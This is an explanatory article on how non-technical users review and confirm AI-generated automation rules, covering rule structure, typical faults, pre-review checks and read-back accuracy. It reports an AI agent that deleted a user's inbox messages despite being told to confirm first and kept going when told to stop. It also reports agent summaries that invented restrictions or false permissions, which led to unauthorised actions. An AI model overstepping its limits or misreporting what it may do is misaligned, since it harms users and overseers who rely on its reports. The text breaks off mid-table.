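# How Non-Technical Users Review and Confirm Machine-Generated Rules and Settings

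## What does it mean to confirm a machine-generated rule?

A machine-generated rule is an instruction that software drafts from a person's request or behaviour, stores, and then carries out repeatedly without a new request. For example, someone types "turn on the porch light at sunset" into a phone app, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns the sentence into a form that the home's control system can execute. Many products then show a summary and wait for the user's approval before the rule takes effect. At minimum, confirming a rule means giving that approval. People encounter these confirmations in home automation, email filters, workplace workflows and the permissions they grant to AI agents, which are programs that act for a user across email, files, payments and other services.

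Most generated rules have up to three parts. The trigger starts the rule, the condition is what must also be true, and the action is what the rule then does. A rule needs a trigger and an action, but the condition is optional. *Understanding automations*, part of the documentation for the open-source smart-home system Home Assistant, gives the example of a rule that turns on the living-room lights when a man called Paulus comes home after sunset. His arrival is the trigger, darkness is the condition, and switching on the lights is the action. The system checks the condition only when the trigger occurs, so if Paulus gets home before sunset, the lights stay off even after the sun goes down.

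Everyday English tends to blur the difference between an event, which happens at a moment (the doorbell rings), and a state, which lasts for a time (it is raining). Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, pointed out that a rule with a single trigger mostly makes sense when that trigger is an event. Their example from earlier research, "If I am sleeping, turn the stereo off", is ambiguous because the stereo might go off when the person falls asleep or at any time during the night. When a rule combines an event with a state, it usually runs when the event occurs, provided the state holds at that moment, as in the example of Paulus and the sunset.

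A generated rule also differs from an instruction to a chatbot because separate software applies the rule once it is stored. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting", after which the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction could restrain the agent only if the model followed it. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each attempted operation against the user's rules before allowing it, blocking it or asking the user.

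Non-technical users, as meant here, are people who know what they want but cannot read the rule in the form in which the system stores it. Even a simple request can produce a rule that is hard to read. Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, that stores each reminder as a short Python function. The function for "the front door opens while the stove is on" records whether the door was open at the previous check, compares that with the present reading, and checks the smart plugs on the kitchen counter. Almost anyone can say what such a reminder is for, but far fewer could tell from the code whether it will work. Researchers define "non-technical" differently, though. Yan recruited people without professional software backgrounds, which could include someone who writes a little code at home, and some studies of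 rule-making tools mix beginners with near-professionals.

### From request to activation

*A conversational agent for creating automations exploiting large language models* (Gallo, Paternò and Malizia, 2024) presents RuleBot++, a chatbot that uses the language model GPT-4 to write rules for Home Assistant. In the paper's example, a user says that the home has no alarm and asks for an alert if there are intruders. The chatbot first looks up which sensors and devices the home contains. It then proposes using a motion sensor and asks which part of the house to watch, which hours count as night, and what the notification should say. The user chooses the entrance, sets the hours as 12:30 to 5:30 a.m., and accepts a generic message.

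The model uses these answers to draft the rule in YAML, a text format for configuration files. The software then checks that the draft is well formed and that every device in it exists in the home. If the format is wrong, the software sends the draft back to the model to try again, without telling the user. If a device is missing, the chatbot tells the user and suggests alternatives. Neither check compares the rule with what the user wanted, so a wrong rule can pass both.

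The next step is the read-back, a plain-language statement of the generated rule that the user sees before it can run. RuleBot++ lists the rule's trigger, conditions and actions under separate headings. The trigger is motion at the entrance. The conditions are that the user's phone is away from home, or that it is night and the bed sensor shows the user asleep. The actions are a notification and an alarm sound. The read-back appears on the review screen, a page or message where the user can accept, edit or refuse the rule. In the example, the user types "Yes" and the software saves the rule. The wording of the notification, "Intrusion Alert!", first appears in the message after that. The user approves a description of the rule and never sees the YAML code that later runs.

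The last step is activation, the moment from which a rule can have effects. In Home Assistant a rule that is on reacts to its trigger, and a rule that is off ignores it. Saving and activating can be separate steps, and products differ on this in ways that a user could easily miss:

- Microsoft has its assistant Copilot summarise a proposed Outlook inbox rule and create nothing until the user confirms. The summary includes the fact that the rule will apply to future emails only.
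- In the "Help me create" feature of its Home app, Google first shows a short overview of the draft. The user then continues to a screen with the individual parts, edits them if need be, and saves. A draft with errors can be saved, but it stays inactive until the user has fixed them.
- A separate tool, which Google's *Create home automation scripts with AI* explains, is for people willing to edit a script. There a valid script becomes active as soon as the user saves it.
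- For workplace workflows, Dailybot's *Building automations with AI*, a vendor's guide, has the user open each part of the draft, correct it, and run a test before a separate activation step.

So a tap on "Save" puts a rule into force in one product and merely files it in another.

Machine-generated drafts can be wrong often enough that users need to judge whether each one is right before confirming it. Chan and colleagues report that their first version was 45.5% accurate, and that a revised version was 76.7% accurate when ten new participants tried it. These drafts were for reminders, where a mistake leads to a missed or pointless message. Rules that control locks or move money need more careful review before users confirm them.

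### A request and its stored rule

Suppose a user tells a smart-home app, "When everyone has gone out, turn the heating down and lock the front door." Such requests are ordinary; Google's sample prompts include "Lock all the doors when everyone's away." The software drafts and stores the following rule, where Anna is one of the people who live in the house.

| Part | What the user asked for | What the system stored |
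|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "When everyone has gone out" | Anna's phone leaves the home area |
| Condition | (nothing further) | None |
| Actions | "turn the heating down" | Set the thermostat to 15 °C |
| | "lock the front door" | Lock the front door |

A check like the one in RuleBot++ would let this rule through, since the phone, the thermostat and the lock all exist and the parts are in order. The person looking at the review screen has to judge whether the right-hand column matches the request in the middle column. On a real screen, the two may not be side by side. If the request has scrolled away, the person has to compare the read-back with their memory of what they asked for.

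### How approving a rule differs from approving an action

A user who taps "lock" in a phone app on the way out locks the door at once, sees the change in the app, and can undo it with a second tap. Blackwell explains in *First Steps in Programming* that this kind of use is easy because the current situation stays in view, each action has one visible effect, and reversing the action restores the situation. He argues that setting up behaviour for later removes these guarantees, and that this is what makes programming hard, whether the person is writing software or setting a video recorder.

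Blackwell gives two reasons why people cannot see everything such an instruction will affect. It applies at a future time, and it applies to a whole class of situations, most of them not in view. A user who locks the door at 8:15 knows what sort of morning it is, but a user who approves the heating-and-door rule on a Sunday evening is deciding about mornings that have not happened yet, including the one in January when the pipes might freeze and the one when a plumber is due at ten. Blackwell connects this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in the theory of planning. A planner can think through the consequences of an act only if there is some boundary beyond which the act changes nothing. That boundary is clear when a user taps "lock", but a user confirming a rule has to work out where it lies.

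A mistaken rule can do more harm than a single mistaken tap because it repeats the error whenever its trigger occurs, until somebody notices and traces the result back to the rule. That can take a while, since people set up such rules so that they don't have to pay attention to them. Huang and Cakmak mention doors that unlock at the wrong time and thermostat settings that nobody reverts, and the person who set up the rule may not see either error. A rule that one person confirms may also affect others in the home. Google restricts "Help me create" to adult administrators of a home and warns that the resulting automations may affect all of the home's devices and members.

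When a user tells Copilot to act on existing emails, Microsoft requires confirmation only if the command affects more than five of them. A new inbox rule always requires confirmation, even if it will affect only one message a month. This distinction seems sensible, because a user can check five moved emails and move them back, but can't check emails that haven't arrived yet.

The contrast is slightly different for AI agents, because the rule often permits actions that the agent chooses. In Yan's design, a user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole category of actions, such as spending money or deleting something. An "allow" or a "never" is a standing rule, which a person approves once and which settles or triggers many later actions. An "ask" defers the decision to a runtime approval, a request to approve one action when the agent is about to take it. *On the Regulatory Potential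 of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats rules about when an agent must seek approval as a way for users to change its default behaviour, and has them override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. The heating-and-door rule is also a standing rule, because it triggers actions directly and no one is asked again when the lock turns.

### Understanding the rule and judging it

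A confirmation protects people only if the person confirming understands the rule and judges it. Understanding the rule means knowing what will trigger it and what it will then do. Judging it means comparing it with what they wanted and being prepared to reject it. A user may read every word about Anna's phone carefully and still misunderstand when the door will lock. Even a user who could easily understand the rule may tap "Save" while distracted, without considering whether it is what they wanted.

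In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor similarly separates noticing a security message, such as a browser's warning about a fraudulent site, from understanding it. People have to notice the message and pay attention long enough to take it in. This is harder when they are distracted, when the message is long, or when they have seen it so often that they pay less attention to it, which is called habituation. They also have to understand the message, which can be difficult because of its vocabulary, its sentence structure or the idea it conveys. Cranor's example of the lock icon in web browsers shows both kinds of failure. Some users in the studies she cites had never noticed the icon, an eye-tracking study found that most did not look for it, and most users do not understand what browser security symbols mean. A larger icon might help people notice it but would not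 help them understand it.

She offers her framework as a checklist for designers, not as a precise model of the mind. It needs some adjustment for review screens. A review screen stops users until they respond, so hardly anyone will fail to notice it. But they may not keep paying attention to it, since the quickest way past the screen is to accept.

Confirming a rule properly also depends on willingness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person supervising a high-risk AI system needs in order to reduce its risks: the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to keep paying attention), and fitting intentions. Knowledge corresponds to understanding the rule. Judging the rule takes both attention and the intention to catch a mistake, and someone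 who mainly wants to be finished may lack that intention even while reading. The power to change things depends on the product, because pressing "Refuse" must actually stop the rule from taking effect. Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophy, psychology and law to make an argument about high-risk systems, and a householder setting the heating has neither the training nor the role of an appointed supervisor. Their analysis still helps distinguish the reasons a confirmation may fail, but it doesn't show how often each occurs at home.

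Both achievements also depend on a description that matches the code. Gallo and colleagues had 16 people, five of them with no programming experience, create rules with RuleBot++. In one task, the model wrote the wrong sensor into the stored rule for nine of the 16. The users never saw the code, and they could not have caught the error by reading the description carefully.

Another participant in the same test confirmed a faulty rule even though the chatbot had described it accurately. The task was to have the coffee machine switch on when the user gets out of bed between 7:00 and 7:30 on a working day. The participant phrased the request loosely, and RuleBot++ made the working day the trigger and the empty bed only a condition. Gallo and colleagues do not establish why the participant confirmed the rule. Clearer wording might have prevented the mistake if the participant misread the description,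 but it alone would probably have changed very little if the participant skimmed it.

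## What can be wrong with a generated rule, and what can software catch first?

The heating-and-door rule has at least three faults. It uses only Anna's phone to detect whether "everyone" has left, so it runs when she leaves even if someone else is at home. Nothing turns the heating up again, so the thermostat stays at 15 °C until somebody changes it. The door can lock while Ben, who also lives there, is in the garden without a key.

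Only the mistake about "everyone" is clearly a translation error. The user did not ask for the heating to come back on and probably never thought about the garden, so software that followed the sentence exactly could still have produced a rule with both of those problems. Software is limited in what it can catch because it can check a draft against a grammar, a list of devices or a set of examples, but not against what the user had in mind.

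### Kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a misread word. The reminder system that Chan and colleagues built turned "after dinner" into a trigger that fired after any meal, so a reminder to take supplements after dinner could also arrive after breakfast. When a participant mentioned a microwave, the system tended to build the rule on the microwave's sensors, even if the participant had asked for a reminder at a set time.

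A generated rule can also omit part of the request. One participant wanted a reminder an hour after waking, but the generated code detected the end of sleep and left out the one-hour delay. An omission like this is hard to spot because the remaining rule looks complete.

Software may also fill a gap without telling the user. If a request gave no date or repetition, the first version of the reminder system added "today" and "once" after the user had confirmed the reminder in the chat. A person who wanted a daily reminder could have got only one. The 15 °C in the heating-and-door rule is a similar default, since the user said only "down".

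Everyday speech makes such guesses likely. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming*, analysed 205 recorded attempts to set up complicated home automations by voice and gesture. Some requests, such as "make the light warmer", gave no value. One speaker described a sleep mode that would start when they lay on the couch, then withdrew that condition. Software that misses the correction adds a condition the speaker no longer wants.

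Confusing an event with a state produces a rule that runs at the wrong times or not often enough. In a rule that turns the heating down "when everyone has gone out", the phrase may mean the moment the last person leaves or the whole time the house is empty. If the software stores the moment and a schedule raises the temperature at five o'clock while the family is still out, the rule won't lower it again, because the last person left hours ago. If the family switches the rule on from a holiday cottage, the heating stays up until they have come home and gone out again. Careful wording in the read-back can distinguish the two meanings, but the software still has to pick the right one.

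A related distinction explains the missing step that turns the heating up again. Huang and Cakmak distinguished instantaneous actions, such as sending a message, from extended actions, such as brewing coffee, which finish by themselves, and sustained actions, such as switching on a light, whose effect lasts until something changes it. Turning the heating down is a sustained action. A person who thinks of the rule as "low heating while we are out" will expect the heating to go back up afterwards, but the stored rule contains no instruction to raise it.

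The rule may also involve the wrong device or person, as when RuleBot++ stored the wrong sensor. Shi and colleagues note that many people can't give a device's exact name and describe it instead, as in "sofa light". In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a daughter has left breakfast in the fridge and wants her mother to eat it. About half the participants addressed the reminder to the mother, while the others wrote it from the daughter's point of view. The first version of the software got 7 of 32 requests right, and some of the faulty rules depended on irrelevant sensors, such as the front door's.

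A rule that is right by itself can still clash with an existing one. *AutoIoT* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a home where one rule turns on the air conditioning above 25 °C and another turns on the heater below 25 °C. The cooling sets off the heater, although either rule alone would look harmless on a review screen. *TAPInspector* (2021), a paper on verifying sets of home rules, also covers duplicated actions, which are redundant when the action is a notification but can do harm when it is a payment. If two rules issue opposite commands at once, the outcome depends on how the platform handles simultaneous actions.

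Many of these faults also make it harder to predict correctly what a rule will do. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) identified ten classes of bug, which concern control flow, timing, and users' mistaken expectations, and found this effect for most of them. In the online study, 153 participants each worked with one way of expressing time in rules and predicted what a series of ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug.

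The researchers wrote those rules, so the participants had no request of their own to compare them with, and nobody had to approve the rules. The result still suggests that software should remove the bugs it can find before a person reviews the rule, because many bugs make the rule harder to judge.

### How a valid rule can lose part of the request

Atlassian, which makes the workplace wiki Confluence, found that forcing a language model to produce only valid rules could hide faults. In the rule generator the company described in 2024, a model first selects a trigger and other components from a list, then fills in their settings. Ordinary software turns the result into the stored rule.

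At first, the developers told the model that every rule must have exactly one trigger and at least one action. Users did not keep to this format, and could ask for a rule with no trigger or for an action that Confluence did not offer. Because the model still had to return a valid rule, it could leave out whatever did not fit. The user would see a well-formed draft with no sign of the omission.

Atlassian therefore began letting the model return invalid selections, which ordinary software then detects. If a user wants a label added "when a page is published and a comment is added", the model lists two triggers, and the software tells the user that a rule can have only one. If a user asks about changes to a whiteboard, the model may invent a whiteboard trigger, and the software tells the user that Confluence may not support the trigger they want. The user still reaches the rule editor, where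 they can choose a trigger by hand.

The software also checks names. The model has no access to a customer's pages, so it outputs the name of the page the user wants, such as "Decisions", and the software searches for it. If the search finds no match, or several with no way to choose between them, the software leaves the field blank and the user has to fill it in. A blank field on a review screen is much easier to notice than a wrong page.

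This is a developer's account of its own product, not a measured comparison, but the reasoning applies to other rule generators. It could explain how the model replaced "everyone" with Anna's phone. The smart-home app may have a trigger for one phone leaving the home area but none for the last person leaving. A model that has to choose from the app's list of triggers will then pick one phone. If it could instead write "everyone has left", the draft would be invalid, and the app could ask the user whose phones to follow.

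### How often generated rules are right

Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. For rules about the home, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that 76.7% of generated reminders were correct, though they tested only 60. This figure is among the more informative because participants phrased their own requests and a reminder counted as correct only if its code fully matched what the person wanted.

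The improvement from 45.5% was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 12.9% to 77.8% for reminders about food left in the microwave, but fell from 71.0% to 44.4% for reminders about supplements after dinner, though the 44.4% covers only nine requests. The researchers changed the prompts, the conversation and the models at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. The second version used GPT-5 to write the code, and a system built on a newer model may do better.

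Workplace rules can have more steps, and a draft can fail before anyone checks whether it does the right thing. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested two models on generating workflows for a commercial platform, with 232 attempts each. In the first version of the system, 31.5% of one model's attempts and 39.2% of the other's produced a workflow with a valid structure, meaning only that it matched the required format and displayed correctly. The researchers used another language model to judge separately whether the workflow did what the user had asked.

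Other tests also show that a draft in a valid format doesn't always produce a correct result. *Chat2Workflow* (2026) compared 15 models, and all of them produced workflows in a valid format more often than workflows that did the task. A vendor's figure for the share of valid drafts is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share that work correctly.

Higher scores have to be read alongside the tests that produced them. Shi and colleagues' AwareAuto system scored 91.7% on complicated home automations in 2024, but with an earlier generation of models and a dataset from a previous study, so the score is weak evidence of how well a current product would work for a new user. *LocalIntent* (2026) tests small models that run on a laptop, using only clear rule requests that the system can carry out, some of which overlap with the examples in the prompt. The paper therefore does not present its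 results as evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar requests.

### Checks that can run before anyone reads the rule

Software can examine a draft in several ways before it asks for approval. The table applies five checks to the heating-and-door rule.

| Check | What the software compares | Result for the heating-and-door rule |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The draft and the grammar of the rule language | Passes |
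| Allowed vocabulary | Devices, settings and actions in the draft and a list of those that exist and are permitted | Passes |
| Test cases | What the draft does and the outcomes somebody specified beforehand | Fails if a case has Anna leaving while Ben is at home |
| Conflicts | The draft and the rules already in force | Passes if no other rule affects the heating or the lock |
| Changed decisions | What happens with the draft and what happens without it | Lists the times when the door would lock with Ben at home |

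Checks of syntax and vocabulary take little effort and catch drafts that could not run as intended. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models that operate smart homes, includes a case in which the model chose the right water heater and the right command but left out required settings. In another, the model was supposed to make the stair and corridor lights come on at half brightness when somebody was there, but it inspected the sensors and never wrote the rule. A program can detect both failures by looking for the missing parts. Developers can also use the vocabulary check to forbid an action. Atlassian, for example, does not let its model generate the action that sends data to an outside web address.

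Test cases go further because they check what the rule does. Each case pairs a situation with the right outcome. For example, the door should stay unlocked when Anna leaves and Ben is in the kitchen. The stored rule fails that case. But someone has to write the cases, and most households have none. An app could invent a few situations and ask the user what should happen in each, although the user would then still be doing part of the review.

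Writing general requirements may be no easier. The public repository with the abstract of *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* also lists a survey of 447 people recruited online. The survey tested techniques from tools that analyse home rules. Participants had to write policies, which state what a home should or should not do. In some scenarios over 90% wrote a suitable policy, and in others nobody did.

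To find conflicts, software needs to check all of the user's rules together. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, a tool that points out problems the rules may cause and lets the user simulate them step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 end users, it helped people identify and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. However, participants in the survey of 447 people did not necessarily object to the patterns that such tools flag.

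Cheng and colleagues also have software resolve the conflicts. Their system translates the rules into a mathematical form, searches for four kinds of conflict, and has a language model write a new set of rules without those conflicts. The repair can change a rule that was already right, so a user should see the draft after the last repair. An earlier approval would apply to a different rule.

To produce the list of changed decisions, the software takes a set of situations, such as the past week's sensor records, and compares what would have happened with and without the draft. For the heating-and-door rule, the list might show that the door would have locked at 8:10 on Tuesday while Ben's phone was still at home. The software leaves the user to judge whether that would have been a mistake.

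### The "Model as Author" pattern

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) combines several of these checks in a procedure called "Model as Author". The procedure is meant for organisations that apply written policies, and the worked example is the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." The procedure runs as follows.

1. An operator sets the limits. The draft may refer only to claims and their amounts, and the only thing it may conclude is that a claim needs a receipt. The operator also supplies test cases that the model never sees.
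2. The model receives the sentence and the permitted vocabulary and writes a draft. The software stores the draft as text and does not run it.
3. A checker refuses any draft that has a syntax error or reaches a forbidden conclusion.
4. The checker tries out the remaining drafts in a copy of the system. It counts the cases that fail, notes whether any of them passed before, and reports whether the draft changes existing conclusions.
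5. If a draft fails, the software returns it to the model with the checker's message. It stops after three attempts, or earlier if the same message comes up twice running.
6. If a draft passes, the software marks it as ready for adoption. A person then adopts, edits or refuses it.

Handschuh and colleagues ran the procedure five times with a live model on one policy sentence. All five runs ended with a rule that passed six hidden cases. Three drafts passed at the first attempt, and two needed one repair each, both for the same syntax error.

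The success of the repairs depended heavily on how the checker phrased its messages. Starting from the same faulty drafts, the model succeeded on the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was only "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message explained what to change. In a wider test with 36 drafts for 12 policies, messages that named the fix raised the number of successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

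A developer might instead ask a second language model to look for mistakes. Handschuh and colleagues compared such reviews with static checks, which analyse rules without running them. The static checks found every error the researchers had planted in how the rules fit together, however many rules there were. The model reviews did much worse on large sets. At 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule, one that can never take effect, in only 2 or 3 of 10 artefacts. Static checks are also cheaper for faults of this kind.

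The same order of steps would suit a smart-home app, but the success rate may not be the same. The five runs all used one sentence containing one number, and the researchers had test cases ready. "When everyone has gone out" is a harder sentence because its meaning depends on who lives in the house and how the app detects that they have left.

### What remains for the reviewer

Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure misses drafts that are well formed and pass every case but are still wrong in a situation that no case covers. The heating-and-door rule could become such a draft. Suppose a test case exposes the mistake about "everyone", and the software changes the trigger to the last registered phone leaving the home area. It also adds a rule that restores the heating when the first phone returns. The new draft passes the test with Ben in the kitchen and clashes with nothing.

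On Saturday, Anna and Ben drive to the shops while Anna's father, who is visiting and has not registered his phone, waters the tomatoes. The door locks behind him. The checks did not catch this problem because nobody had written a test case with a visitor in the garden, and the past week's records would not have included one either.

The rule's text doesn't show that it is wrong, because the same text would suit a couple who never have guests, or one who keep a spare key in the shed. Whether it suits Anna and Ben depends on their household and on what they want, and the software has no record of either. The purpose of the review is to catch rules that pass every check but are not what the person wanted.

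## How can the description be kept true to the rule that will run?

A user can catch an unwanted rule only if the read-back describes the rule the software stored. RuleBot++ stored rules with the wrong sensors, and its read-back did not show the error.

Software can write a read-back from the user's request or from the stored rule. For the first version of the heating-and-door rule, in which Anna's phone is the trigger, the results would differ:

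- From the request: "When everyone has left, turn the heating down and lock the front door."
- From the stored rule: "When Anna's phone leaves the home area, set the thermostat to 15 °C and lock the front door."

Users can't see the fault from the first text. It repeats their own words, so they will probably agree with it, and it would read the same if the stored rule unlocked the door. The second text mentions a phone, a home area and a temperature, none of which the user asked for. Ben might read it and wonder what happens when he is still in the kitchen.

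A chatbot can make the first kind of mistake without copying the request. If one model writes the rule and the description in the same conversation, the request is part of its input both times, so it may describe the rule the user asked for instead of the one it wrote. A safer design gives the describing software only the stored rule.

The description also has to be complete. RuleBot++ left out the wording of a notification, which matters little when users are alerting themselves, but would matter if the rule sent an automatic reply to customers.

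### Templates and model-written text

The simplest way to describe a stored rule is with a template, a sentence with gaps that ordinary software fills from the rule, such as "When [name]'s phone leaves [place], [action]." Filling the gaps cannot add a condition that the rule lacks, and the same rule always produces the same text. A developer can still write a bad template, but the mistake then appears in the description of every rule of that kind, so a single test can expose it. Handschuh and colleagues recommend templates over a language model wherever the developer knows the audience and the wording in advance.

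However, templates cover fewer rules than language models do. A developer has to write a phrase for every trigger, condition and action, and a rule with three conditions and an exception becomes a long sentence that is hard to read. Rules stored as free-form code, like the Python reminders that Chan and colleagues generated, may have no named parts to copy into a template's blanks. A language model can describe such code in everyday words.

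The risk is that the model adds something. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured a related kind of invention in AI agents. When an agent runs out of room for its history during a long task, it writes a summary, drops most of the history and continues from the summary. Chu gave agents made-up office and coding tasks with an exact record of what they were allowed to do, and looked for summaries that contradicted the record.

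On new tasks, 13 of Qwen3-8B's 1,044 summaries (1.2%) stated a restriction that did not exist, as did 26 of gpt-oss-20b's 1,094 (2.4%). One Qwen3-8B summary and 14 gpt-oss-20b summaries stated a false permission. Both models are small, with about 8 billion and 20 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The true error rates are probably higher, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, and people who rechecked a sample found more errors than the AI readers had.

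One summary reported that a colleague had approved renaming something, although he had since withdrawn the approval. False permissions like this can lead agents to take unauthorised actions. When Chu replaced them with neutral filler and ran the agents again, unauthorised actions fell from 24 of 120 runs to 7. Chu chose that comparison after seeing the data, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 of 48 to 11.

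These summaries were notes an agent wrote to itself about a long task. A read-back describes one short rule, which should be easier, and larger models may do better. But if even one read-back in a hundred contained an invented detail, a company whose users confirm 10,000 rules would show them about 100 false descriptions.

Part of the problem was a vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. A developer who has a model write read-backs could look for similarly vague lines in the prompt.

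A description can also combine a template with text written by a model. In a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Selects, Rules Write", the model writes the words around a gap without receiving the value that fills it. Software inserts the value and rejects any model wording that contains a digit. For the heating, the model might write "The thermostat drops to" and the software would add "15 °C".

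A hackathon entry that generated public hazard alerts used a weaker version, in which the model received the facts and software checked them afterwards. A model with 8 billion parameters kept the official hazard term and all the facts word for word in 99% of 120 alerts when it filled prepared slots, and in 45% when it translated freely. A model with 70 billion parameters did so in 98% and 71%. Handschuh and colleagues took these numbers from the entrants' files and did not rerun the test.

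Even when the values are locked, the rest of the sentence can be false. For example, "The thermostat drops briefly to 15 °C" contains the right number and no others, but nothing in the stored rule supports "briefly".

### Back-translation

Software can test a model-written description by turning it back into a rule. The procedure has four steps.

1. The software takes the stored rule, *r*.
2. A model turns *r* into a plain-language text, *d*.
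3. A second model receives *d*, without *r* or the user's request, and writes a rule from it, *r′*.
4. Ordinary software compares *r* with *r′*. If they differ, it withholds *d* and asks for a new text or falls back on a template.

The table shows what could happen to three descriptions of the heating-and-door rule.

| Description *d* | Rule *r′* written from it | Comparison with *r* |
|---|---|---|
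| "When everyone has left, set the thermostat to 15 °C and lock the front door." | The trigger is the last phone leaving | Different trigger |
| "When Anna's phone leaves the home area, turn the heating down and lock the front door." | The thermostat has no target temperature | Missing value |
| "When Anna's phone leaves the home area, set the thermostat to 15 °C and lock the front door." | Same as *r* | Match |

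The third description passes even though the rule is still wrong, because back-translation compares the description with the rule, not with what the user wanted. If the rule never turns the heating back up, an accurate description won't mention turning it back up, and the two will match.

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on tools for double-checking AI output, distinguishes two problems a person may discover at this point. The output may not match what the person intended, or the intention itself may need to change. Anna's phone is an example of the first, and the door that locks while Ben is in the garden is closer to the second. Comparing *r* with *r′* will not find either problem, but an accurate description gives the user a chance to notice them.

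The fourth step has to compare the rules themselves, because two texts can look alike while the rules behind them differ. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, ran this kind of round trip on 587 access-control policies for Amazon's cloud service. These policies are standing rules about who may do what with which files. A model explained each policy, rebuilt a policy from the explanation alone, and explained the rebuilt policy.

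Among models designed to reason before answering, the two explanations were 90.7% to 96.0% similar on average, depending on the model, but the rebuilt policy had the same effect as the original in 36.0% to 93.7% of cases. A check that compared only the explanations would have missed many of the differences in effect.

These figures also suggest that back-translation would raise false alarms. When *r* and *r′* differ, the description may be wrong, or the second model may have misread a correct description. For a home app, a false alarm means another attempt, which seems acceptable.

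A false match is worse. If the description leaves out the temperature and the second model fills in 15 °C by default, the rules agree only by luck. A model that checks its own text may also repeat its misreading, so Handschuh and colleagues want the reader to be a different model, or at least to have a different prompt. In one hackathon entry they cite, which covered 2,078 instructions, a second reader with 70 billion parameters reduced the share with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%. The entrants again reported these figures themselves.

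A simpler check would search the description for a required word, but it could pass a description that means the opposite. Handschuh and colleagues point out that a search for "admitted" also matches "not admitted". In a home app, a search for "lock" would match "unlock the front door".

### Letting the user compare and correct

The user can also make the comparison. Handschuh and colleagues' "Model as Translator" pattern puts a language model between a person and a set of rules, to translate in both directions. In their example, an applicant asks whether she has a place on a master's programme. The model turns her question into a request with fields for the operation, the programme and the applicant. The software runs the request only if each field names something on a fixed list. The rules then determine the answer, and the model puts it into a friendly sentence.

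If the model picks the wrong programme from the list, the request is still valid, so the applicant gets a correct answer to a question she didn't ask. Handschuh and colleagues therefore regard showing the person a back-translation as the main safeguard. A second model can't check the choice with certainty, because only the applicant knows which programme she meant.

A user who sees a mistake may still not know how to fix it. A person who typed "everyone" and got Anna's phone may try "everybody", then "the whole family", and get Anna's phone each time. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) addresses this with grounded abstraction matching. The software translates its generated code back into a sentence that the user could have typed to get exactly that code. The user can then edit the sentence and resubmit it.

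The sentence is "grounded" because it corresponds systematically to the code and starts from something the user wants to do. A tutorial example usually does neither for its reader. For the heating-and-door rule, the app might offer "When Anna's phone leaves the home area, set the thermostat to 15 °C and lock the front door." The user can change "Anna's phone leaves" to "the last of Anna's and Ben's phones leaves", and also learns that the app tracks phones rather than people.

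Such a sentence shows the user how to ask for the system's interpretation of their request, which is a different aim from explaining it. The paper acknowledges that the two aims can conflict. A good way to request a rule may be too terse to explain what the rule will do on a Saturday with a visitor in the garden. For a standing rule, the user may need both a sentence to edit and a fuller description to judge it by.

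### Describing what a rule permits

Some rules are hard to understand even if every part has an accurate description. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who wants to share a few songs online. One statement in her policy lets everybody read every file. A second denies everybody access to all files except the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. Together they let people read only the songs and the lyrics, but a reader who sees "everybody may read every file" has to work that out.

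Their tool, PolicySummarizer, calculates the overall effect first and uses a language model only to make the result readable.

1. Software translates the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It turns the formula into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts those requests and no others.
3. From the automaton it extracts a pattern that matches the name of every accessible file. The pattern is exact, but for the musician's policy it runs to more than 4,000 characters.
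4. A language model rewrites the pattern in a short form, in this case one that covers the songs and the lyrics.
5. The software measures how well the short pattern agrees with the exact one. If the score is below a limit that the user has set, it shows the exact pattern instead.

The score in the last step divides the number of file names that both patterns match by the number that at least one of them matches:

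*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* is the set of names matching the exact pattern and *B* is the set matching the short one. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no names. Because names could be any length, the software counts only those up to a fixed length, which was 100 characters for the Amazon policies.

For 497 of 546 Amazon policies, the short pattern matched the exact one perfectly. For 27, it had no overlap or almost none, even though the researchers kept the best of the model's five attempts. Without the fifth step, a user could not have told those 27 from the others. The choice of minimum score also matters, because the score counts names without weighting them by importance. A summary could score 0.99 and still omit the one folder that holds the salaries. Vatsa and colleagues advise requiring a score of 1 when the stakes are high.

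They then tested the tool with 41 people from software-engineering and academic networks, including graduate students and current or former software engineers. Acting as security auditors, the participants did two tasks. In one, they inspected a policy in which several strict statements distracted from a broad one that opened every storage area. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but had the same effect, and listed what had changed. They worked first from the policies in JSON, the text format Amazon stores them in, and then with PolicySummarizer.

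| What participants had to work out | Correct from JSON | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
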